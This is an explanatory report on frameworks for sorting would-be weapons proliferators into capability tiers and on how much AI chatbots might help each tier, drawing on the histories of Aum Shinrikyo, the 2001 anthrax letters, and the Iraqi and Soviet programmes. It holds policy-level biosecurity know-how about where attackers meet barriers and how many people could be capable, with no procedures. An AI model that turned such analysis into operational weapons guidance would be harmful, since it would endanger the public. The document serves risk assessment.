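# Which threat actors AI helps most: novices, mid-tier groups and state programmes in weapons proliferation

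## What are the tiers, and how are actors sorted into them?

Weapons proliferation is the spread of weapons, or of the materials, equipment and knowledge for making them, to people and governments that did not have them before. Those who might seek biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons range from a curious teenager with an internet connection to a government ministry with its own laboratories. Nearly all of them can now use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

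How much a chatbot helps depends on who is using it. A clear explanation of a textbook chapter is very useful to someone who has never opened the book, but hardly useful to its author. Analysts therefore sort possible actors into tiers, which are classes of actors with similar skill, organisation, money, equipment and time. They draw the lines between tiers in different places, and some never say where. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a paper written for a master's degree at Tsinghua University, argues that this makes results hard to compare. Two AI companies may appear to measure the same danger while assuming different attackers, and therefore measure change from different starting points.

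### Capability, intent and uplift

Tiers sort actors by capability, meaning what they could do if they tried, and not by whether they want to do it. A high tier therefore does not mean a high chance of attack. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, judged that states were unlikely to field large-scale biological attacks in the near term because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise, though it noted the US State Department's concern about possible capabilities in North Korea, Iran, Russia and China. But lone attackers, terrorists and apocalyptic groups have a record of trying, so on this reading the actors best able to build a biological weapon are not the ones most inclined to use it.

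An actor's baseline is what they could do with the internet, books and colleagues but without AI, and it is often above zero. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University concluded that both scientific novices and experts can cause biological harm without AI.

Uplift is the improvement over the baseline that AI brings, and there are two ways to state it. Write p₀ for an actor's chance of success without AI and p₁ for the chance with it. Relative uplift is the ratio, p₁/p₀. Absolute uplift is the difference, p₁ − p₀. The two can rank the same pair of actors in opposite orders, as some invented numbers show:

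| | Without AI (p₀) | With AI (p₁) | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A novice | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5 times | 0.4 percentage points |
| A trained group | 10% | 20% | 2 times | 10 percentage points |

A headline that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed would be accurate if their chance of success rose from one in a thousand to one in two hundred, but they would still be very unlikely to succeed.

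Both figures are per actor, so the number of actors matters too. Suppose a thousand such novices and two such groups make an attempt. The expected number of extra successes is then 4 among the novices (1,000 × 0.004) and 0.2 among the groups (2 × 0.10). With ten novices instead of a thousand, the novices' figure drops to 0.04, below the groups' 0.2. Two analysts could therefore agree on every probability in the table and still disagree about which tier to worry about, if they expect different numbers of people to try. A success by a group may also do far more damage than a success by one person, which these numbers don't measure.

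AI may also change how many people try. According to CSET, the mere perception that a chatbot lowers barriers could draw in people who had assumed that such weapons were beyond them. Suppose n₀ actors would try without AI and n₁ would try with it, with average chances of success p₀ and p₁. The change in expected successes is n₁p₁ − n₀p₀, which can be positive even if the chatbot gives no useful help and p₁ equals p₀. Tests of what people can do with a model don't measure this effect, because it works through intent.

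AI may also raise the ceiling by letting already capable actors do what no one could do before, rather than bringing weaker actors up to existing methods. This uplift can't be measured as a ratio, because the baseline is zero. Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued for this possibility on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Engineers have made materials much stronger than anything in nature, and he sees no reason why nature should set the upper limit for pathogens. He therefore worries about uplift even to a state such as Russia, which is already at the top of any scale of expertise.

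The last distinction is between explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is what people can write down and pass on as text. Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that is hard to put into words, and people gain it by doing a task or by working beside others who can do it. The difference matters for AI because language models learn mostly from text. How far they can help with tacit knowledge is a contested empirical question.

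### Five tiers

This report divides the full range of actors into five tiers. The tiers combine several existing schemes and have deliberately plain names. No published scheme has exactly these five.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Someone with at most a general science education | Practical experience in the relevant field |
| Trained individual | One person with university or professional training in a relevant field | Experience of weapons work; colleagues |
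| Mid-tier group | A non-state group with some trained members, some money and some equipment | Weapons experience; state backing |
| Well-resourced organisation | A large, funded body with several experts and its own facilities, including the programmes of less capable states | The depth and experience of an advanced programme |
| State programme | An advanced government weapons effort with experts, facilities, testing and institutional memory | Little that money can buy |

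Each step up this table adds something different. The first, from novice to trained individual, adds training. The next adds other people and some resources, and the one after that adds facilities and real experts. The top tier differs mostly in accumulated experience, since an organisation there has built and tested weapons and retains the knowledge of how to do it. A group can easily have members, money and premises but nobody with the relevant training, and the table has no obvious place for such a group.

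Few studies cover all five tiers. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers lone actors and very small groups and leaves misuse by states to separate analysis. Limiting a study this way is sensible, but it means that findings about "AI and bioweapons" usually apply to only one or two tiers.

### What one person knows

The earliest of the schemes behind the five tiers sorts people only by expertise. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programmes, sets it out in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), and Zhang summarises it. Novices have a general education but no specific or practical expertise. Sub-experts have advanced theoretical knowledge and a discipline of their own, but have never developed a weapon. Experts have both theoretical knowledge and practical experience.

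Ouagrham-Gormley's sub-expert category is useful because it separates scientific training from weapons experience. Someone with a doctorate in microbiology, whom a layperson would call an expert, is a sub-expert on her scale until they have also done weapons work. The trained individual in the table above is a sub-expert working alone. CSET's "scientifically naive" user, who has little or no scientific knowledge or laboratory experience, is roughly her novice.

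Zhang matches this scale to the levels of knowledge in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a set of test questions for measuring hazardous knowledge in AI models. Its designers distinguish general knowledge of a field, expert knowledge of a discipline within it, and knowledge specific to weapons. A sub-expert has the first two, while an expert also has deep knowledge specific to weapons.

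She draws the line at weapons experience because she thinks people who have read everything still fail without tacit knowledge, which makes it a binding constraint on weapons programmes. Zhang adds the sociologist Harry Collins's division of tacit knowledge into weak, somatic and communal forms. Weak tacit knowledge could be written down, but nobody has bothered or wanted to. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the hands and senses, like a cyclist's balance. Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a group of practitioners, and newcomers pick it up by joining them. A chatbot seems to have a decent chance of supplying the weak form and a much poorer chance of supplying the other two, so its usefulness depends heavily on which kind an actor lacks.

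A scale of expertise doesn't measure anything else about an actor, so a sub-expert gets the same label whether they work alone in a rented flat or in a forty-person organisation with a budget.

### People, money and time on one scale

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research institute RAND, defines five levels of "operational capacity" for attackers. RAND used them to work out how much security a company needs to protect its model weights from theft. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and a thief who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions and applies them to the theft of research know-how.

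| Level | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure already in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major |
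| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several relevant professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast, with state resources such as legal cover |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level, built up over decades |

The numbers are an improvement on words such as "sophisticated" or "well-resourced" because a reader who disagrees can see what to dispute. The levels describe operations rather than organisations, so the same government can operate at two levels, depending on how much a target matters to it. By RAND's account, the most capable states can mount an OC4 operation more than a hundred times a year, and they keep OC5 for the handful of targets they care about most.

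RAND's scale has the drawback of treating all of an attacker's capacities as rising together. RAND acknowledges that attackers vary in funding, expertise, workforce, access and infrastructure, and that it is simplifying these into one scale on which each level includes the capacities of every level below. It describes the levels as thresholds along a continuum and tells readers to pick the closest level and adjust.

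The simplification already causes problems at OC3, which includes both teams of ten professionals with a million dollars and the disgruntled employee, who has far less money and skill but can walk into the building. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that the two share a level because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. That makes the grouping useful for deciding how much to spend on security, but poor for predicting what a chatbot would add, because the team and the employee lack quite different things.

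The scale also needs care when it is applied to weapons of mass destruction. Its bottom level already assumes some professional expertise in the relevant field, so true novices fall below it. RAND puts well-resourced terrorist organisations at OC3, so that level is the closest match for mid-tier groups. "Infrastructure" means equipment for breaking into computers, and a group could have plenty of it but no laboratory. The top levels are the least certain. RAND asked experts which methods of theft were feasible at each level, and they agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5.

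### Which kind of help suits which tier

Unlike the two schemes above, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) links each actor to what AI might do for it. It assesses 18 language models using a risk framework that the lab wrote with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing. It uses four tiers for biological risks.

The top tier is moderately capable groups, which have hundreds of researchers, doctoral-level but not world-class expertise in biology, and facilities like those of a biotechnology company. Somewhat capable groups have tens of researchers with doctoral expertise in narrow areas, and may have access to a university laboratory. Highly skilled individuals have post-doctoral expertise in a specific field and limited access to facilities. Novices know less biology than an undergraduate and have whatever equipment they can keep at home.

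Shanghai AI Lab credits these tiers to a 2024 report by Rose and colleagues, which Zhang identifies as work from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. According to Zhang, the original separates individuals from groups and grades each on biological research and on skill with AI, which covers doing AI research, training large models and customising existing ones. The lab's version describes the biology and the facilities but leaves out the AI skills.

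The laboratory uses the same report for experts' expectations about two AI capabilities. The first is expert-level scientific knowledge and reasoning, which means explaining and combining findings from several fields and judging whether an idea is feasible. The second is troubleshooting practical laboratory work, in which a model reads a protocol, finds the error and suggests a correction.

| Tier in Shanghai AI Lab's scheme | Expert-level knowledge and reasoning | Troubleshooting laboratory work |
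|---|---|---|
| Moderately capable groups | Considerable uplift | Moderate uplift |
| Somewhat capable groups | Considerable uplift | Significant uplift |
| Highly skilled individuals | Considerable uplift | Significant uplift |
| Novices | Moderate uplift | Significant uplift |

Only the two middle rows get the stronger grade in both columns, which is roughly the simplest form of the claim that AI mainly helps mid-tier actors. The largest groups presumably already have people who can fix a failed experiment, so AI troubleshooting adds less. Novices gain from the troubleshooting, but the experts expect high-level reasoning to help them less, perhaps because novices can't act on it.

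The table records expectations, though, and Shanghai AI Lab says the experts "hypothesize" them. The laboratory then tested the models with automated question sets and did not compare people who had AI with people who did not. Its results can therefore show that a model answers troubleshooting questions well, but not that a somewhat capable group gains more from those answers than a novice does. The grades are also in words, with no indication of whether the experts were thinking of ratios or differences, and the invented numbers earlier show how much that can matter. The table covers only two capabilities from a longer list. Shanghai AI Lab left out autonomous biological research and the linking of language models to specialised biological tools because there were no standard tests for them, but it warned that these could bring a qualitatively different kind of uplift.

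In this scheme, novices know less than an undergraduate and highly skilled individuals have post-doctoral expertise, so there is no row for somebody with an ordinary biology degree, though there must be many such people. The trained individual in the five-tier table is a broader category partly to cover this gap. The scheme's top row corresponds roughly to the table's well-resourced organisation, and no row corresponds to an advanced state programme.

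### A profile instead of a rung

Instead of ranking actors on a single scale, Zhang proposes grading each one on six attributes, each with its own tiers, and keeping the six grades separate. Zhang drew the attributes from earlier work on terrorism, weapons and cyber attacks, including RAND's levels, and intends them to apply to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats.

| Attribute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
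|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (S) | Basic: prompts a model through existing interfaces | Intermediate: runs its own copy of a model | Advanced: builds tools and workflows around models | Expert: alters a model's weights | Pioneer: does what the field thought impossible |
| Prior domain knowledge (P) | Uninformed | Aware: knows the concepts, can follow a protocol | Educated: has some specific expertise, can plan an approach | Skilled: carries out and troubleshoots work independently | Authoritative: intuitive mastery, innovates |
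| Organisational capacity (C) | Siloed: one to four people who do everything | Group: about 4 to 12, informal leadership | Specialised: 12 to 30, defined roles | Structured: 30 to 100, central command | Institutional: 100 or more, with formal keeping of knowledge |
| Operational infrastructure (I) | General: what any member of the public can get | Privileged: use of restricted or institutional resources | Dedicated: its own purpose-built facilities | Extensive: large facilities it can sustain | (no fifth tier) |
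| Financial capacity (F) | Under $1,000 | $1,000 to $50,000 | $50,000 to $1 million | $1 million to $10 million | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon (T) | Under a day | A day to a week | A week to a month | One to six months | Over six months |

Technical sophistication is skill with AI, while prior domain knowledge is skill in the field where the harm would occur, so a brilliant programmer who knows no chemistry could score high on the first and low on the second. Infrastructure is what the actor has now, and financial capacity is what it could still buy. Infrastructure is privileged if someone else can withdraw access, as a university can by taking back a researcher's key card, and dedicated if the actor controls it, for example by owning the building.

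Each actor's profile is then a list of six grades. Zhang's example for this domain is a radicalised graduate researcher with training in microbiology, access to a shared university laboratory, very little money and several months of commitment, written as [S2, P3, C1, I2, F1, T4]. Zhang suggests that AI is of little use to this person for filling gaps in knowledge but might matter more as a planning aid or collaborator. A test aimed at this profile should therefore give planning tasks to people with real expertise, such as doctoral students, rather than knowledge questions to second-year undergraduates.

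Five attributes have five tiers each and the sixth has four, which gives 29 tiers and 12,500 possible profiles, compared with five levels on a single scale. Most of these profiles probably match no real actor, since an institution of a hundred people is unlikely to have less than a thousand dollars, and actors with money tend to acquire facilities over time. Zhang keeps the attributes separate to catch unusual combinations, and because a blank field in a table is easier to notice than an unstated assumption.

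The evidence behind the grades varies in quality. For money, Zhang relies mainly on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in today's money. The evidence for the top financial tier is thin, and Zhang calls that tier preliminary. For time, one source is a database of American terrorism cases, of which 272 had usable dates. A quarter of those plots took 286 days or more, so well over a quarter may belong in the top time tier, which starts at six months. Because a 5 is fairly common for time but very rare for money, adding the six grades into one score would combine unlike things. Zhang also warns that no single grade should settle the overall judgement.

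Assigning the grades also takes judgement. Zhang gives the graduate researcher an S2, although the table suggests S1 for someone with little experience of AI beyond consumer chatbots. The paper's other example, a criminal gang with "intermediate" fluency in AI, gets S3, the tier labelled "Advanced". These are small slips, or perhaps small disagreements with the labels, by the person who wrote the definitions. Zhang checked the taxonomy against a published list of criteria for a good one, but reports no trial in which several people graded the same actor independently. Such a trial would be easy to run, and worth running before companies adopt the scheme for the threat actors in their safety policies.

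Zhang's design has two further limits. Its attributes measure capacity, so it leaves out motive, as does every scheme here. It also gives a group a single grade for knowledge, even if the group consists of one skilled chemist and nine people with no laboratory experience. Zhang allows ranges, such as P1 to P4, which help with uncertainty about an actor but don't show who in the group can do what.

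Even so, with the profile, each of the five tiers can be seen as a set of grades that tend to occur together. One rough translation of the tiers into grades follows, though a reader could reasonably shift most of the entries by one.

| Tier | Knowledge | Organisation | Infrastructure | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | P1–P2 | C1 | I1 | F1–F2 |
| Trained individual | P3–P4 | C1 | I1–I2 | F1–F2 |
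| Mid-tier group | P3–P4 | C2–C3 | I2–I3 | F2–F3 |
| Well-resourced organisation | P4–P5 | C4–C5 | I3–I4 | F4–F5 |
| State programme | P5 | C5 | I4 | F5 |

This table omits time horizon and skill with AI because both vary so much within the lower tiers. A novice may be an excellent programmer and may have years to spare.

### One cell on several rungs

Zhang mentions in passing the kind of small extremist cell that has a lot of knowledge and little else. An invented example has five members with advanced degrees in relevant fields and years of laboratory work, though none has ever worked on a weapon. They have lost their institutional posts and the access that came with them. They have $8,000 in total, use an ordinary consumer chatbot and have given themselves a year. Their profile is [S1, P4, C2, I1, F2, T5].

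No row of the translation table fits the cell, which has too many members for a trained individual and too little equipment for a mid-tier group. RAND's scale fits even less well, although the comparison is a little unfair because that scale was made for computer theft. The cell's lack of infrastructure puts it at OC1, its budget at OC2, and its five experienced professionals somewhere between OC2 and OC3, while its year of work matches OC4. Choosing a single level means either rounding up to OC3, which credits the cell with a budget of up to a million dollars, more than a hundred times what it has, or rounding down to OC2, which treats its five specialists as one capable person.

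A second invented group has twenty members with defined roles, $3 million, its own premises and a time horizon of several years, but no member has studied science beyond general science at school. Its profile is [S1, P2, C3, I3, F4, T5]. A hasty analyst might call both groups moderately capable and put them in the same tier.

A chatbot would help the two groups in different ways. The first group already has the explicit knowledge and much of the general laboratory skill. It lacks equipment and money, which a model cannot supply, so any uplift would have to come from better planning or more efficient use of scarce resources. The second group lacks knowledge. A model could explain some of it, and the group could also use its money to recruit people who have the rest. A trial that gave complete beginners a well-equipped laboratory and a chatbot would approximate the second group fairly well,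 but a company could learn almost nothing about the first group from it.

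## What could each tier do before AI?

*A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) looks back at predictions made after Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995. Senior American politicians and scholars said that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. In a 2005 survey by Senator Richard Lugar, which GovAI cites, experts put the chance of an attack with such weapons at 50% over the next five years. The predicted mass-casualty attack did not happen.

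CSET researcher Stephanie Batalis told Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history, whereas analysts of cyber attacks have a huge sample of successes and failures to learn from. The low number could mean that few people are able to carry out a biological attack, or that few want to. The cases below are few, but they give some idea of which explanation fits which tier.

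### Novices

Amateurs have achieved very little. Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, counts one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001, which were probably not the work of an amateur. The four other incidents she lists killed no one: a salmonella attack meant to influence a local election, a release of fruit flies against Californian crops, and two attempts to send ricin, a plant toxin, by post.

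Even this short list overstates what lone novices have done. Followers of the religious leader Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh carried out the salmonella attack as a group in Oregon in 1984. It made hundreds of people ill, which shows that people with no advanced weapon can hurt many others. A jihadist in Cologne made some ricin in 2018, but German police arrested him before he could use it. GovAI lists the case among agents that fall short of weapons of mass destruction. Others only wrote about biological weapons, as the Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik did in his manifesto.

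Nobody knows how many amateurs have tried, so the known cases can't give a success rate. Someone who buys a few pieces of equipment, makes no progress and gives up will probably never appear in a list of incidents, so these lists over-represent people who got far enough to attract the police.

Before AI, novices lacked practical experience more than information. *AI and Biorisk*, by Batalis, describes what a beginner could learn without AI. American high-school students who take Advanced Placement Biology carry out a simple genetic engineering exercise, and more than 75,000 people have taken part in iGEM, an international student competition in engineering living systems. Manufacturers and universities post introductory laboratory videos. Batalis concludes that the barrier to scientific information is low even for beginners, but that they still have to make a long series of practical steps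 work, and many of these sources give them no practice at those steps.

In a GovAI report, Luca Righetti estimates that without further help from AI, about 20% of people with a PhD in laboratory biology could make a virus in a laboratory, compared with 1% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics and 0.1% of everyone else. These figures are judgements informed by interviews and case studies, not measurements, and they leave out the risk of getting caught.

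### Trained individuals

Letters containing anthrax spores, posted to American news organisations and senators in the autumn of 2001, killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI eventually attributed the letters to Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had spent much of his career working on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors charged him. The Justice Department concluded that he had acted alone and closed the case in 2010.

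No court tested that conclusion. In 2011 a National Research Council committee, which had reviewed the laboratory evidence at the FBI's request, found that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax in the letters came from. The committee was not asked to judge whether Ivins was guilty, and the FBI's case also rested on ordinary detective work. GovAI still describes him only as a suspect.

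If the FBI was right, Ivins carried out the deadliest biological attack in modern American history alone and with almost no money. But he would have been a very unusual trained individual. He had decades of practice with anthrax and access to one of the few laboratories equipped for it, on a base that had once housed the American biological weapons programme. In Zhang's grades he would be at or near the top for knowledge, and he would have had privileged infrastructure without paying for it. A microbiologist with the same degree in an ordinary university department would have started far behind him. If the FBI was wrong, the letters may not be evidence of what one person can do.

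Olvera asked two experts how many Americans have the skills and facilities to misuse viral genomes, and got very different answers. Matt Sharkey of RAND started with about 100,000 biology faculty and doctoral students, removed those without the right skills or equipment, and estimated 6,000 to 10,000 in universities, or up to three times as many with the private sector included. Michael Montague, of the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute, started with a larger population but assumed that only one person in a hundred has unsupervised access to a laboratory for long enough, and estimated 40 to 70. They disagreed mainly about how hard one technical step is and whether colleagues would notice someone working at night.

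This disagreement affects how we explain why attacks are so rare. If only 40 to 70 people in the country are capable, it would be unsurprising if none of them had ever wanted to commit mass murder. The obvious explanation for why nearly all of a group of 10,000 or more haven't attacked is that they don't want to. Righetti's 20%, applied to the roughly 150,000 laboratory biologists in his model, gives about 30,000 capable people, which is much closer to Sharkey's answer.

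Few people seem to want to carry out an attack. Transformer points out that the United States produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, and that the number of people with advanced training has grown since 2001 without a matching rise in attacks. Olvera adds that biological weapons are poorly suited to most purposes. An attacker can't control when or where a disease spreads or easily protect their own side, so someone with a grievance and a goal will usually find a gun or a bomb more useful. This reasoning is weaker for someone who wants to kill indiscriminately, but few people want that, and even fewer also have the right doctorate.

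### A cult with money

Aum Shinrikyo is the best-documented case of a non-state group that tried to build these weapons. It began in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio in Tokyo, and by 1995 it had about 10,000 members and around two dozen properties in Japan, plus offices in the United States, Germany and Russia, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, had long predicted an apocalypse. In 1990 the cult spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election, won hardly any votes, and started trying to bring the apocalypse about.

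*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) gives the fullest account of the weapons work. It draws on interviews with insiders, some of them on death row. Japanese investigators had apparently never questioned these members in detail about the biological programme, because it had hurt nobody. Bleek worked on the early stages of the study, so his account is not independent of it.

Some of the cult's plans were absurd. It bought land in Australia to prospect for uranium and sent members to Serbia to study Nikola Tesla's writings on earthquake machines. Its biological and chemical programmes were more serious. GovAI cites an estimate that the cult spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction, out of a fortune of $500 million to $2 billion.

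The biological programme failed completely. Between 1990 and 1993, in two phases of work, the cult repeatedly released large quantities of material in and around Tokyo, but no one is known to have become ill, not even members who exposed themselves by accident. The man in charge had a first degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had done doctoral studies in virology, but he had no practical feel for bacteria, which he was trying to use as weapons. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never had a dangerous organism. He also thinks that if it had obtained one, it would probably have failed to grow it or, if it managed that, to spread it, so fixing any single mistake would not have been enough.

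The chemical programme did kill people. On 20 March 1995 members released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo underground. Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* puts the toll at thirteen dead and more than 5,500 injured, while Transformer, writing much later, puts it at fourteen dead and 50 severely injured. The cult had killed with sarin before, and in December 1994 its members murdered a man in Osaka with VX, another nerve agent. Most of its other attempts to assassinate individuals with chemicals failed. The Tokyo attack also partly failed, because the cult had planned the delivery badly. According to Transformer, the original plan could have killed hundreds of people and perhaps thousands.

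The cult's chemical work went better than its biological work. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led the research on the cult, gave his explanation in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas an appropriately trained chemist can follow a recipe. In this report's terms, the chemical work depended more on explicit knowledge and the biological work more on tacit knowledge.

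Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley puts more weight on how the cult was run. According to Philip Egert's summary of her book in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), Aum chose people for loyalty, governed them through fear and organised the work to avoid detection. It also lost know-how when it moved its operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security. Bleek describes a similar setback in 1990, when police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase and the cult, assuming that a raid was coming, dismantled its own weapons facilities.

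Bad organisation can only be part of the explanation, because the same leader ran both programmes with the same secrecy and fear, and only one failed outright. People can still follow written instructions in a frightened, secretive organisation, but they struggle to learn skills that depend on talking openly about mistakes. Poor management therefore probably did more damage to the biological programme, where the cult had more of those skills to learn.

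### Was Aum a mid-tier group?

Aum's money and property place it among the well-resourced organisations. Its estimated weapons spending was twice the $30 million that GovAI gives for South Africa's biological programme and not far short of the $80 million it gives for Iraq's, though the figures may not all be in the same year's prices. Its knowledge looks much more modest. Aum had ten thousand members, but only about a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the attacks, and Bleek names just two senior members with relevant biological or medical training. The rank and file who staffed the production sites often didn't know what they were making.

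GovAI uses Aum to illustrate the budget of its "somewhat capable group", which has up to tens of people with relevant doctorates. It places Iraq and South Africa one level higher. The lower level seems right for Aum's biological work. Only bodies with several experts count as well-resourced in the table of tiers, and Aum had no real expert in growing bacteria, so this report treats it as a mid-tier group with far more money than usual. A reader interested mainly in the chemical programme could reasonably place Aum higher.

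If Aum was a typical mid-tier group, its failure suggests that such groups can fail even with tens of millions of dollars. But a typical mid-tier group has much less money and could have better scientists, so Aum is poor evidence of what five competent microbiologists could do on a small budget. Aum was also a very strange organisation. Bleek attributes its failure about equally to its bungling and the inherent difficulty of the task, and warns that later groups may be less inept.

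Most violent groups have never made a comparable effort. Al-Qaeda had an income of about $30 million a year, by the estimate GovAI uses, and spent roughly $900,000 on the attacks of 11 September 2001. It could have afforded a programme, but conventional means served it well enough. Its deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote that the group became interested in biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Asahara, after his own failures, came to suspect that the American talk was a trick to waste the time of groups like his. Egert repeats both remarks from Ouagrham-Gormley's book, and they support CSET's worry that people may be drawn to these weapons because they seem easy to make.

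### Iraq and South Africa

Iraq's biological programme shows what a well-resourced organisation could do. Smithson, in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, dates its restart to 1983, after an earlier effort lapsed in the 1970s. Drawing on interviews with United Nations inspectors and on UN records, she estimates that about 500 scientists, engineers and technicians worked on it. In 1984 a microbiologist who had just earned a British doctorate took charge of the research team. By the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq had made biological agents and put them into weapons, which it admitted only after the inspectors forced it to.

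Iraq achieved much more than Aum did, for perhaps a third more money. It could buy through government ministries, recruit from universities and use its own test sites. When foreign suppliers would not provide the largest production equipment, the regime took equipment from civilian plants.

The programme still wasted much of its effort. Smithson writes that by the mid-1980s loyalty to the ruling Ba'ath Party counted for more than grades or technical skill in getting a job there, and that scientists pitched pet projects to officials who may not have understood them. One accepted proposal, which later baffled the inspectors, was to make a weapon from a toxin that can take forty years to cause cancer. Like Aum, the regime had more success with chemical weapons than with biological ones. It began using chemical weapons against Iran in 1983 and killed Kurdish civilians with them at Halabja in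 1988.

Eden and colleagues report that Ouagrham-Gormley counts Iraq and South Africa, like Aum, as failures. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist and one of the reviewers, disputes this for South Africa. Its programme was asked only to produce assassination weapons. It did so, and death squads linked to the apartheid government used them extensively. Hymans's point applies to the whole tier, since a small programme that looks like a failure by superpower standards may be adequate for a small purpose.

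### The Soviet Union and the United States

The Soviet programme was far larger than any described above. The Red Army had begun biological weapons research by 1928, and the modern programme began with a secret decree in 1971, shortly before the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons. Smithson estimates that at its largest it employed about 65,000 people at 40 to 50 facilities, some 130 times as many people as Iraq's programme. GovAI puts its total cost at $35 billion, compared with $700 million for the American programme, which President Nixon renounced in 1969.

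Even so, Ouagrham-Gormley regards both superpower programmes as disappointments. In her article *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), she argues that a programme can gather all the information and expertise it needs and still fail, because how managers organise the work and whether people can talk to each other matter as much. She finds the same problems in big and small programmes, and thinks secrecy makes them worse.

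Some scientists in the Soviet programme faked results, as managers under central planning had learned to do with production figures. Stalin's purges killed many of the early researchers, and for decades the state backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. Later recruits from the best universities were not allowed to talk to colleagues in neighbouring laboratories. Smithson describes several levels of secrecy at which scientists learned a little more about the purpose of their work, and few people ever knew everything that their own institute did.

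Know-how was also hard to transfer. Egert recounts that when the Soviet Union and the United States moved work between sites or teams, they ran into long delays and repeated failures because much of what the first team knew had never been written down. Ouagrham-Gormley sees the same problem in civilian science. One well-known influenza study took ten years to prepare and four to carry out, but readers of the eight-page journal article get very little of what the team learned.

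The American programme was poorly coordinated, often reorganised and given little priority, though it did not have the Soviet programme's problem of fear. After almost three decades it could research, test and produce biological agents, but it had no weapon that suited what the armed forces wanted to do.

### How much of a failure was it?

The Soviet programme could make hundreds of tons of anthrax, so calling it a failure needs some explanation. Smithson describes it as frighteningly productive, with weapons on standby. Part of that account relies on the memories of defectors, especially Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of the main civilian branch, and American intelligence thought he exaggerated the quantities. But visits to the production sites after the Cold War revealed an astonishing capacity.

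Hymans thinks the disagreement arises because Ouagrham-Gormley never defines success. A general wants a weapon that hits a chosen target, acts quickly and spares friendly troops. Those requirements are hard to meet with a living organism, and the Soviet programme struggled with them into the 1980s. But according to Hymans, an accidental leak of anthrax from a Soviet plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979 might have killed tens of thousands of people in different weather. By Ouagrham-Gormley's account, the weapon was then still years from large-scale testing. A weapon meant only for mass killing may therefore be easier to make than one meant for a battlefield.

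This is a serious objection to taking comfort from the failures of state programmes, because terrorists don't need to meet military requirements. But it doesn't show that a small group could do what the Soviet Union did by accident, because the leak came from an industrial plant of a kind no group has ever had. Hymans himself dismisses the idea of a lone terrorist building a true weapon of mass destruction in a basement.

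Hymans also asks how the Soviet programme achieved anything if its management was as bad as Ouagrham-Gormley believes. She answers that the country could draw on a long history of research in the relevant sciences. Hymans adds a hypothesis, compatible with hers, that the programme's size and fragmentation may also have helped, because they let scientists avoid some of Moscow's control, while scientists in Iraq's small programme could not escape Saddam Hussein's.

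Nuclear programmes have had similar organisational problems, even if biology makes them worse. Lynn Eden, who introduces the reviews, cites Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's research on Iraq and Libya, where frightened scientists and officials gave their dictators unrealistic reports of progress and both nuclear programmes failed.

The main limits in the table below are judgements based on a handful of cases. The evidence is probably better for the top two rows, because inspectors and defectors described those programmes from the inside.

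| Tier | Record before AI | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| State programme | Soviet Union: about 65,000 staff and production on an industrial scale, with long struggles to make usable battlefield weapons | Organisation and secrecy |
| Well-resourced organisation | Iraq: about 500 staff, weapons within eight years of the 1983 restart. South Africa: assassination weapons | Organisation, then scientific depth and equipment |
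| Mid-tier group | Aum Shinrikyo: no known human casualties from biological attacks, thirteen or fourteen dead in the Tokyo sarin attack | Hands-on skill, made worse by organisation; for most groups, wish |
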